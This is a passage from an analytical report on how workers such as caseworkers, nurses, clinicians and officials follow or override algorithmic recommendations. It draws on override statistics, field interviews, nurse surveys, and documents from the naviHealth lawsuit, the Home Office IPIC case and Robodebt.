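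Checking was also fairly easy. The faulty inputs concerned families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) points out that workers could look up the correct information themselves. A caseworker who saw only the score would have been much less likely to catch the error. The records do not show whether workers suspected a fault in the software or gave more weight to the family's history than to the score. Workers' accounts of how they used the tool come from interviews.

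### Systems that staff almost never overrule

Some agencies report far fewer overrides. Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 for cases in which a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in its *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers, who could raise the automatic level but not lower it, kept it in 95% of cases.

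Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014. A job centre clerk entered answers to 24 questions, and the software assigned a profile that determined what kinds of help the person could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues at the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation. The government abandoned the scheme in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis.

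| System | How staff could depart from the recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail, low and moderate risk, 2011–13 | Judge gives a few words of explanation | About 54% |
| Allegheny, highest scores on screen | Call worker needs approval to screen out | 34% |
| Bail in the mid-Atlantic city | Judge may override for any reason | 18% |
| VioGén | Officer may raise the risk level only | About 5% |
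| Polish job centres | Clerk may change the profile | 0.58% |

The override rates in this table depend partly on where the designers set the recommendation. Kentucky's judges are at the top and Polish clerks at the bottom, but this order is not simply a ranking of independence. Kentucky recommended lenient bail for 90% of defendants when judges were giving it to about a third. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4, instead of scores below 14. The same decisions would then have produced far fewer overrides. If software recommended exactly what clerks already did, its override rate would be zero even though it had no influence.

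The Spanish figure also does not record disagreement from officers who think a risk level is too high, because they have no way to lower it. This rule is sensible if missing a dangerous man is much worse than protecting a woman who turns out to be safe, but it means the 95% includes an unknown number of officers who disagreed.

In both countries, the person who could overrule the software also entered the answers it used. A clerk who thought a man belonged in another profile could adjust the answers until the software assigned him to it, much as Colorado's caseworkers did with fictitious data, and the database would record no override.

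Even an accurately recorded low rate of changes has several possible explanations. Polish clerks may have agreed with the profile. Niklas later mentioned lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief in the system's objectivity as reasons for the low figure, and only the fear is clearly pressure to comply. The two practitioners in the earlier example both agreed with a system 95% of the time, but one caught far more errors than the other. VioGén's 95% agreement rate is not enough to tell which of them a typical officer resembles.

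Changing a system's recommendations would reveal more about its influence than counting overrides. If officials merely agree with the recommendations, their decisions should stay much the same when the system stops making them. Albright describes David Hausman's study of US immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release. This suggests that the recommendations had considerable influence, although the risk predictions changed at the same time, so officials may partly have been responding to those.

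Angelova and colleagues cite work by Finkelstein and others showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do. This may be because doctors know when a guideline doesn't apply. But if a doctor would ignore a guideline for her own mother and follows it for other patients, some of her compliance at work, where she answers to others, may come from pressure. A similar comparison is hard to imagine for a police officer or a clerk.

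### Clinicians' use over months and shifts

Most of these records show what people did when shown a recommendation. Using a system for months might also change how well they judge without it. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy but still did some examinations without it.

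In the three months before they started using AI software, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI may have made the doctors less focused or less motivated when they worked without it.

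If so, the harm goes beyond any single wrong recommendation, because a doctor who has lost the habit of searching is also less able to notice what the software misses. But the study did not randomise exposure to AI, and the patients before and after may have differed. In the later period, examinations with the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Unless the software made doctors worse even while they were using it, something else had probably changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload. A fall over three months also might not be permanent.

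*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested SHAKED, a tool that combines several language models, in a large hospital's emergency department over four weeks. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that the trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. Doctors' use of the tool still fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units.

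Use also fell within each shift. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on duty. If that rate held, a doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 7% chance after eight hours. Doctors were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, so they had not given up on it entirely.

Yesil blames fatigue, but hours on duty measure it only roughly. A growing queue could also explain the result, as could doctors finishing with patients they had already assessed. The fall over four weeks may be partly due to novelty wearing off, as may have happened with Kentucky's bail recommendations.

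The result seems to conflict with the expectation that tired or busy people rely more on a computer. This may depend on which option takes less effort. A doctor had to open SHAKED to get its advice, so a tired doctor could save time by ignoring it. A sepsis alert appears automatically, and if the protocol makes rejecting it slower than accepting it, a tired nurse could be more likely to comply.

Low use also distorts override rates. If doctors open a tool mainly when they are unsure, a hospital that counts only the recommendations they read will find that they accept a lot of advice. The count will leave out the cases in which they were confident and did not open the tool, including those in which its recommendation would have differed from their judgement.

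## Interviews, observation and surveys in workplaces

In Allegheny County, call workers screened out about a third of the child welfare reports with the highest risk scores and screened in the rest. The decision records don't show how many of those the workers thought were worth investigating, but researchers later visited the office and asked.

### What the call screeners knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, report on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews at the county's hotline office, roughly five years after the software was introduced. They watched nine call screeners and two supervisors at work, asking them to think aloud, and interviewed them and two more supervisors. Participation was voluntary and anonymous.

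A screener takes the call, searches public records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides. The software's score, from 1 to 20, estimates the risk that the child will enter foster care within two years. A case that scores 18 or more must be screened in unless the supervisor goes through an override process.

Screeners learn things on the phone that are missing from the data. They thought some families had high scores only because parents in custody disputes kept reporting each other. In another case, the score seemed to be high because of the father's record, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. They also screened in a low-scoring family because the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting.

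The jailed father is a good example of Meehl's "broken leg". Other reasons were weaker. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who said that a prison term from ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be true of that family, but the remark could also reflect an old habit of underrating a fact that does predict harm.

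The workers knew much less about the software. The county publishes documentation on the model, but it deliberately told its own staff little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. The workers developed their own theories and sometimes bet on what the next score would be. Many of their guesses were right, but several workers believed that more people in a report meant a higher score, although additional children lower it. One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then watched a score rise after new allegations were added.

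Secrecy did not entirely prevent manipulation. When entering data, one participant avoided going "super crazy on allegations" that might raise the score unfairly.

### Monthly meetings about overrides

An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory screen-ins. The workers knew of no official limit on overrides, but believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed the score against their own best judgement. One said this usually happened when a family's history produced a high score but the new allegation raised no safety concerns, and explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

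Staff also had to write an explanation for each override. The software's designers meant this to make them reflect, but workers found it tedious. Those who used the explanations to report possible errors said administrators usually ignored them or explained why the score was right. Some gave up, and workers believed they disagreed with the software less often than before. Someone who saw only a falling override rate might conclude that workers had come to trust the software.

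Caseworkers, who have to investigate every family that is screened in, also complained to one supervisor about cases she had sent them because she followed the score against her own judgement. She found these decisions hard to explain because caseworkers don't see the score.

Some people followed the score for reasons other than pressure. One supervisor described being unsure about a case, seeing a high score and becoming confident that it should be investigated. A screener found the score useful for cases such as a dirty house, where cultural differences might distort the screener's own view. Another followed it more when in a hurry. The first two may have been using the score well, but the third sounds closer to automation bias.

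Another screener, C1, said that the score had never changed any of their recommendations. The researchers then watched C1 switch from screening a case out to screening it in after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," C1 explained, although the score was below the mandatory threshold. C1 therefore felt pressure beyond the written rule, which an interview alone would have missed.

The researchers saw only seven screeners' recommendations and 14 supervisors' decisions made with the software, so they could not estimate how often workers followed it against their own judgement. The interviews also do not show that the workers' judgement was better. Workers mostly asked whether a child was in danger now, while the software predicted removal from home within two years. A worker who reluctantly screened in a family with "no safety concerns" may have helped a child who would have been harmed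 a year later.

Workers do not always feel this kind of resentment. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment that randomised child protection workers' access to a risk tool for each family, found that access reduced harm to children. The researchers, who were independent of the tool's developers, heard no aversion to it from the workers. But *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), a review of research on American child welfare, describes frustrated workers "being pressured into using these algorithms" to standardise decisions, so Allegheny is probably not unique.

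### How they kept some independence

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, reached a more positive conclusion about the same office, that workers were "not blindly following" the score. Following the software in every case would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the screen-in rates of Black and white children, and the workers' decisions reduced it to 9. The two papers have the same ten authors, so they are not independent, but they do not contradict each other. Between August 2016 and May 2018, in cases open to discretion, the software flagged about 29% of the children for mandatory screen-in. Workers could disagree with the software about the rest without asking anyone.

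Other features of the job helped screeners use their own judgement. According to Cheng and colleagues, screeners assessed each case and made a recommendation before they ran the software. C1's change of mind shows that workers do not always keep to their first decision, but having made one lets them know when they disagree with the software. Screeners had also spoken to the caller, and they sat close enough together to ask a colleague why a score of 19 did not match anything on the page.

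*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), by Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina, is based on fieldwork with radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists were diagnosing breast cancer, diagnosing lung cancer and assessing children's bone age. The AI software often contradicted their first impressions without giving reasons. Radiologists in only one department regularly used its results, after working out how these related to what they could see for themselves. Those in the other two did not let the results affect their final judgements.

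These radiologists could resist the software because they had already formed a view and could look at the image again when the software disagreed. But radiologists who set aside every result they cannot explain also discard correct ones, much as Küper's dermatologists did.

In *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin studied how legal professionals in American criminal courts used risk scores and how web journalists used traffic figures. In both settings, these tools affected daily work less than managers intended. People resisted by dragging their feet, gaming the software or openly criticising it. A judge has more room to do this than a call screener, because she is unlikely to be called to monthly meetings about her override rate.

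### Nurses who have to respond to every alert

Melissa Beebe and Adam Hart, the nurses who objected to sepsis alerts, both said they were told to treat the patient. Other rules are milder. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, although about half were false. These evaluations took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk.

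A rule like that takes up nurses' time but still lets them decide what the patient needs. A false alarm rate of one half is not obviously bad, because even an accurate system raises many false alarms when few patients are seriously ill. The rule is harder to defend if nurses are so short of time that checking one patient means neglecting another. Kaiser replied that its monitoring tools are rigorously tested and that care teams still make the decisions.

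Beebe's unit at UC Davis also tried the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that sent nurses alerts about changes in vital signs. Beebe found the alerts vague and said that nurses who asked questions were treated as resistant to technology. After about a year, UC Davis dropped the device, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. That conclusion supports Beebe's criticism of the alerts, which readers might otherwise discount because Beebe is a union representative.

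Nurses' accounts of sepsis software are mixed. The University of California, which runs UC Davis, described emergency departments that put every patient through a laborious sepsis protocol until a model helped staff rule out those at little risk. Software can therefore free nurses from a rule as well as impose one. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gave another reason for optimism in an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*. He said a nurse may not worry about a heart rate that rises slowly from 87 to 107 over several hours, but a model can combine it with a slight fever and an old wound infection. He also worries that companies build such tools without involving nurses and add to nurses' work.

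Vendors and hospitals mostly defend the quality of their systems. Scientific American reports that later evaluations found a widely used sepsis model from the medical records company Epic much less accurate than its marketing suggested. Epic replied that the model had improved outcomes in clinical studies and that a newer version performs better. Hart's hospital said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Epic could be right about the outcomes and Hart could still have been ordered to follow a bad alert, because a model's benefit to most patients doesn't determine what happens to a nurse who ignores it.

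### Watching the nurses

The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) draws on interviews with seven current and former Kaiser call centre nurses, who advise patients by phone. They said that managers routinely criticised calls longer than 15 minutes, that call times affected monthly performance scores, and that AI had rated their empathy and tone of voice.

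One nurse, who asked not to be named, spoke to an elderly woman who had just learned that she was dying. The nurse wanted to comfort her but cut the conversation short, wondering, "Am I going to get disciplined for going off script?" Another nurse, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line with a suicidal man for more than an hour until the police arrived, although she expected the call to raise her average call time for weeks. Sanchez, a union steward, had not seen anyone lose their job over long calls.

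Both nurses knew what they thought the patient needed and that providing it might count against them, though neither was rejecting a recommendation about treatment. Kaiser said that it does not use average call time to assess performance. The nurses could be mistaken about how their scores are calculated, or local managers could be using a measure that head office says it does not use. The Markup published the interviews as the nurses' union was starting contract talks with Kaiser in which AI was likely to be an issue, so both sides had reasons to present the facts favourably.

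*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) looks at a wider range of tools. Wells and Park wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies. They asked nurses in focus groups which AI tools they encountered, added others from industry and news sources, and revised the list after a workshop. They then examined three products: Timpani for scheduling shifts, Oxevision for monitoring patients, and Epic's software for medical charts.

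According to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news brief about the report, the complaints came from union nurses. They said Timpani had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. Wells and Park open with "Susan", a fictional nurse assembled from real experiences, who cannot find anyone able to override the schedule. Because she is a composite, her story cannot show how often these problems happen or whether any one nurse faces them all.

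Their most relevant finding is that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible if a tool makes a mistake. A nurse in that position might follow an alert to be safe even if her manager would have supported an override.

Wells and Park write as advocates. The AI Now Institute considers AI in healthcare insufficiently regulated, and AFT's *Healthcare workers must be vigilant about how AI is used* describes Wells urging nurses at a union convention to scrutinise the AI in their workplaces. Focus groups of union members are a good way to find problems that managers have missed, but they are likely to produce more complaints than a random sample of nurses would.

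*Why some nurses see AI as workplace 'surveillance'* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the Michigan Health & Hospital Association disagreed that AI is a tool for monitoring staff and said its main purpose was to improve patients' outcomes. Software bought for that purpose can still record how fast a nurse responds to an alert.

### Counting disagreement

Surveys reach many more nurses than interviews do. National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, received answers from more than 2,300 nurses in 2024 (Advisory Board, 2024). *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) covers a survey about tracking at work. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* gives results from a 2026 survey by the website Nurse.org.

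| Survey | Finding | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United, reported by Advisory Board | 69% of nurses whose employers used software to rate how ill patients were said their own assessments differed from it | How often they differed, who was right and what the nurses did |
| The same survey | 40% of nurses whose employers used software to predict outcomes, complications or discharge needs could not change its scores | Whether they could still treat the patient as they thought best |
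| Tracking survey, reported by Diaz | 65% reported behavioural tracking | Whether it covered overrides or led to discipline |
| Nurse.org | 22% trusted AI tools to support safe care and 39% were unsure | Whether nurses who distrusted the tools followed them anyway |

A nurse who assesses hundreds of patients a year will almost certainly disagree with any system about some of them, so the 69% is less alarming than it sounds. The 40% is more closely related to pressure, because these nurses could not record their disagreement in the score. If the hospital uses such scores to decide how many nurses a ward needs, a nurse may be free to treat her patient as she thinks best but have too few colleagues to do it.

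The union also has a position to defend. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* calls it one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of AI in its members' workplaces, though not of every use. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports that the union has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations and wants nurses protected from discipline if they disregard automated advice. Members who share these concerns were probably keener to answer its questions.

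Differences in willingness to respond can distort a survey. Suppose 10% of nurses have followed an alert they thought was wrong because they feared discipline, and these nurses are five times as likely as others to fill in a questionnaire about AI. They would make up about 36% of respondents. A larger sample collected in the same way would look more precise but be just as biased.

Nurse.org's low figure for trust does not rule out automation bias among most nurses. The students in Skitka's experiment also underrated their aid, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. Software can also mislead a nurse who never consciously decided to trust it. ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* describes how a nurse named Breslin entered a patient's room without a mask because an automated handover report had not mentioned that the patient had COVID. Before the software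 was introduced, Breslin could have questioned the emergency nurse directly.

### What people can report about themselves

Breslin discovered the omission because the patient turned out to be infected. When nothing draws attention to an error, practitioners who relied too much on the software will not know they did, so they cannot report it in an interview. Others may give mistaken reasons for their decisions, like the pilots who remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. Interviews and surveys are therefore a poor way to measure how common automation bias is.

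Interviews are much better at revealing compliance without belief. A supervisor who screens in a family while thinking the case is harmless knows that she disagrees, and usually knows what she is afraid of. The Allegheny interviews recorded both the private judgement and the reason for abandoning it, which no experiment or database in the earlier sections did. The workers had little obvious reason to invent an account that does not flatter them.

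Some people may still misremember whether they doubted a recommendation. A nurse who followed an alert that proved wrong may later believe that she had doubted it all along, while one whose doubts proved unfounded may forget them. People who fear their employer may also say too little or decline to talk. Allegheny County gave researchers access, but many agencies do not, and those that refuse may have more to hide or may just have less time.

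Researchers could avoid several of these problems by choosing nurses at random from staff lists and asking them about specific cases soon afterwards. They could ask each nurse about the last alert she thought was wrong, what she did about it and what she expected to happen if she ignored it. This would be more useful than asking whether she had ever disagreed with an alert, because almost everyone is likely to say yes. If the researchers also had the patient's record, they could compare her answer with what she did, and perhaps find out whether her doubts were justified.

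## Internal documents, lawsuits and public inquiries

Practitioners describe in interviews what they fear will happen if they disagree with a system, and their employers' records can show whether those fears are justified. These records rarely become public unless an employee leaks them, a patient sues, or a campaigner or an inquiry demands them. They can therefore show that pressure exists and how it works, but not how common it is.

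The evidence also varies in weight. A former employee's complaint or a claimant's court filing is an allegation until someone tests it. A leaked list of performance goals proves what managers wrote, but not always what they did. A finding by a judge or an inquiry carries more weight because they have heard both sides.

### Staying within 1% of the forecast

After leaving hospital, an older American may need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. If she has Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the government's Medicare insurance, her insurer decides when to stop paying. Many insurers have passed this work to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought in 2020. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company's software, nH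 Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and forecasts how many days she will need.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth in 2023 for STAT, a health news site, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They reported that case managers, mostly nurses and therapists, ran the software and followed each patient's progress. Case managers who thought a forecast was too short could press for more time, but a physician reviewer could refuse. Case managers also had to think about their own performance figures.

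According to internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman, the company set case managers a goal of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the forecast in 2022 and less than 1% in 2023. It added up the days for all of a case manager's patients, so under the 2023 goal ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days in total.

The 2023 goal may have tightened the limit less than it appears, because it counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention these. Suppose ten patients are each forecast to stay 17 days, and one returns to hospital after five. The other nine could then stay about 9% longer than forecast without breaking the 2023 limit of 1%. If the 2022 goal left out short stays, those nine could have stayed only 3% longer.

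A limit this narrow is also hard to apply fairly to one employee. Suppose patients with a 17-day forecast do need 17 days on average, with a standard deviation of eight days. The table shows how often the total would exceed the 1% limit by chance, even if nobody stayed longer than necessary.

| Patients counted together | Forecast days | Extra days allowed | Chance of missing the goal by bad luck |
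|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (one case manager's current list) | 459 | about 5 | 46% |
| 500 | 8,500 | 85 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 170,000 | 1,700 | 2% |

A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target was based on company-wide data. The company said it was one of several performance measures, that supervisors would look into the reasons for a miss, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient. The target would be reasonable as a company-wide check on the forecasts' accuracy. But one of the documents was a case manager's own list of goals, and a staff presentation included a monthly breakdown of case managers' results against the target.

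Former employees said that staff could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed deadlines for filing paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her case is good evidence that the company held an individual employee to the target, but weaker evidence that it would have fired her just for missing it.

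Several of the former employees found the software useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, and one supported it because patients generally want to go home and are less likely to pick up infections there. The former employees complained that managers treated its forecasts as deadlines. One said the job became "basically not using your clinical judgment". Nursing homes have a financial interest too, and some have profited by keeping patients longer than necessary. A dispute over a discharge date therefore does not by itself show that naviHealth was wrong.

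One training document gave case managers a response to nurses who said a patient was not safe to leave. They were to explain that the forecast already allowed for the severity of the patient's condition and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The question is fair if the case manager is free to act on the answer, because it could reveal a "broken leg" that the forecast had missed. naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay, but a 1% target gives case managers a reason to hope they don't find any.

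### Who decides to stop paying

UnitedHealth's main defence is that the people who face the target do not deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) cites sworn declarations by staff. According to these, case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, may approve a longer stay but not refuse one. If they cannot establish that the patient still qualifies, they refer the case to a physician, who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company says it uses the forecast to help plan a patient's discharge and schedule reviews.

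Pressure on case managers could still increase denials, even if no physician looked at a forecast. Suppose ten patients reach their forecast date and a case manager thinks that four need more time. If she is free to follow her judgement, she approves those four and refers the other six to physicians. If she is worried about her target, she approves one and refers nine. If physicians turned down two-thirds of referrals in both cases, denials would rise from four to six. The increase would be smaller if physicians recognised that the three extra patients had stronger claims.

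Accounts differ on whether the physicians would recognise this. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained internally that physicians were ending payment for patients whom the staff had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics on the date the algorithm gave for them to go home. A supervisor conceded that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read everything.

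Records from an earlier case cast doubt on the claim that physicians ignore the forecast. In 2019, nH Predict forecast that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. A naviHealth medical director cited that number when asserting that Walter had recovered enough to leave, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes described severe pain and showed that she could not dress or use the bathroom by herself. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The records show that the forecast reached the person assessing her coverage, though the director may have cited it without relying on it. Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth.

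Separate rules restricted staff more directly. Front-line reviewers could not approve rehabilitation for most patients who already lived in a nursing home. They had to send these requests to a physician, and employees said physicians usually refused them. naviHealth disputed this, though it also said it did not know its denial rates. In November 2023, managers told staff to stop following the restrictions and use more discretion. "You tied our hands so tight," one employee said of the change. The company attributed the change to an internal review and denied that growing federal scrutiny was the reason.

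### The Senate's figures

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It covers prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care before it begins. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022.

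These figures do not measure the effect of the 1% target, which applied to patients already in a nursing home. They also do not isolate the effect of nH Predict, because UnitedHealthcare was introducing other kinds of automation at the same time. In early 2021, for example, it tested a different model that sped up reviews and increased denials. According to minutes of an internal meeting, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If that was correct, some of the rise in denials may have been justified.

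The documents do show that nH Predict was part of the process. A January 2022 presentation describes a care coordinator completing nH Predict for a hospital patient "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealth now says coordinators stopped using it for prior authorisation in May 2023, the month the Senate inquiry began.

In proposing tighter rules, the subcommittee's staff warned that nurses and doctors "may face pressure to rubber-stamp" what an algorithm recommends. This warning was not a finding that UnitedHealth had disciplined anyone. The staff considered the denial rates troubling whether software or people were responsible. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) repeated that insurers had looked for ways to deny more of this expensive care.

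### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and other patients later joined the suit. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Morbey and colleagues (2026), allege in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* that the company describes the tool's forecasts as recommendations but forbids staff to depart from them, and disciplines or dismisses those who do. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to decide coverage.

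In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two claims based on the insurance contract survived. The question is whether UnitedHealth kept its promise to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Pressure on staff makes this harder to answer, because a nurse who ends a stay to protect her job is still a member of the clinical staff. The legal tests for meaningful human involvement described earlier would require that she had really made the decision, but a contract may require less.

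UnitedHealth also objected to releasing case managers' performance measures, arguing that these could not show whether physicians relied on nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected most of this objection in its March *Order* (2026). It told the company to produce documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. These documents could show whether Lynch's experience was typical. The court did not rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage.

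No court has yet ruled on the central allegation. In August 2026, the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other members. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

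*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes how a claim that the tool has a 90% error rate keeps circulating on social media. The figure comes from the share of appeals that patients win, and few patients appeal. If 50 of 1,000 patients appealed their denials and 45 won, 90% of the appeals would have succeeded, but only 4.5% of all the denials would be known to be wrong. The other 950 denials might include many mistakes or very few.

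One former case manager told STAT that a supervisor instructed her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could start another review. Lynch said a supervisor complained that too many of her patients were appealing. If so, an appeal could worsen a case manager's figures twice, once for the appeal itself and again for the days it added. The company said it asked about appeals to improve its service, and that it issued repeated denials when circumstances changed or it disagreed with the outside reviewer.

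### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases officials should act on, including for enforcement. The case came to light through Privacy International, a campaign group that spent about a year seeking information about IPIC under freedom of information law and published its analysis of the partly redacted documents in 2024.

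According to a training manual reported by The Guardian in November 2024, Home Office officials who reject an algorithm's recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons. Officials who agree with the recommendation don't have to give a reason. They click a button marked "accept" and confirm that other Home Office records are up to date.

If explaining a rejection takes five minutes and an official disagrees with 12 of the day's 40 recommendations, explaining all 12 rejections takes an hour. She might reject only the worst and accept the doubtful ones, as the threshold model would predict. But a rule like this can also be useful, because written reasons for rejections help developers find where the software goes wrong. Requiring a reason for every acceptance might just produce hundreds of copies of the same sentence.

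The Home Office replies that IPIC follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, that it helps staff work through cases efficiently, and that an official reviews every recommendation and remains responsible for the decision. Whether the software learns from data is irrelevant to the pressure on officials, because writing an explanation takes just as long either way. The official's role matters more. Accepting a recommendation hastily could do much more harm if it leads straight to enforcement than if it only moves a file up the queue, where another official may still examine the case properly before anything happens to the migrant.

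The documents describe the procedure but not how officials respond to it. They are not evidence that the Home Office has punished anyone for rejecting recommendations, or that officials accept ones they think are wrong. The people affected cannot easily notice mistakes, because the Home Office does not specifically tell them that the software has processed their case.

### Staff who objected to Robodebt

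An Australian Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 on Robodebt, a government scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The commission could compel witnesses to testify and officials to produce their emails. Robodebt used a calculation rule, not a model trained on data. The rule, called income averaging, divided a person's annual income in tax records by 26 and assumed that she had earned that amount every fortnight.

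Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. She would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and the government would demand repayment unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with years-old payslips. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

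Before Robodebt, compliance officers in the Department of Human Services would often check a discrepancy with the person's employer. The scheme passed that work to benefit recipients, with little involvement from officers. An officer who thought a debt was wrong therefore had much less chance to correct it than a naviHealth case manager had to request a longer stay. Her main option was to complain to her superiors about the whole system.

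Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission about repeatedly raising concerns within the department. In early 2017, Taylor wrote to its most senior official, Kathryn Campbell, describing how the scheme produced false debts. Officials discussed the concerns with Taylor, but the department kept using averaging. Taylor left the public service that year and later likened the scheme to stealing from the department's own customers. Around the same time, an anonymous employee alleged in the press that managers had told staff not to correct errors they noticed unless the recipient complained. The department denied the allegation.

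Campbell told the commission that she had assumed the scheme was lawful, but Holmes did not accept that this excused her. The commission found that Campbell did nothing of substance when she received information indicating that averaging was illegal, and described Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal". The government had conceded in court in November 2019, nearly three years after Taylor wrote to Campbell, that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

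The managers mostly carried on. Taylor's account contains no threat like the one that naviHealth's former employees describe, and she did not lose her job for objecting. Ignoring staff can have much the same effect as threatening them, because people who see that their objections change nothing have little reason to keep making them. Officials also ignored government lawyers, who had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would not comply with the law.

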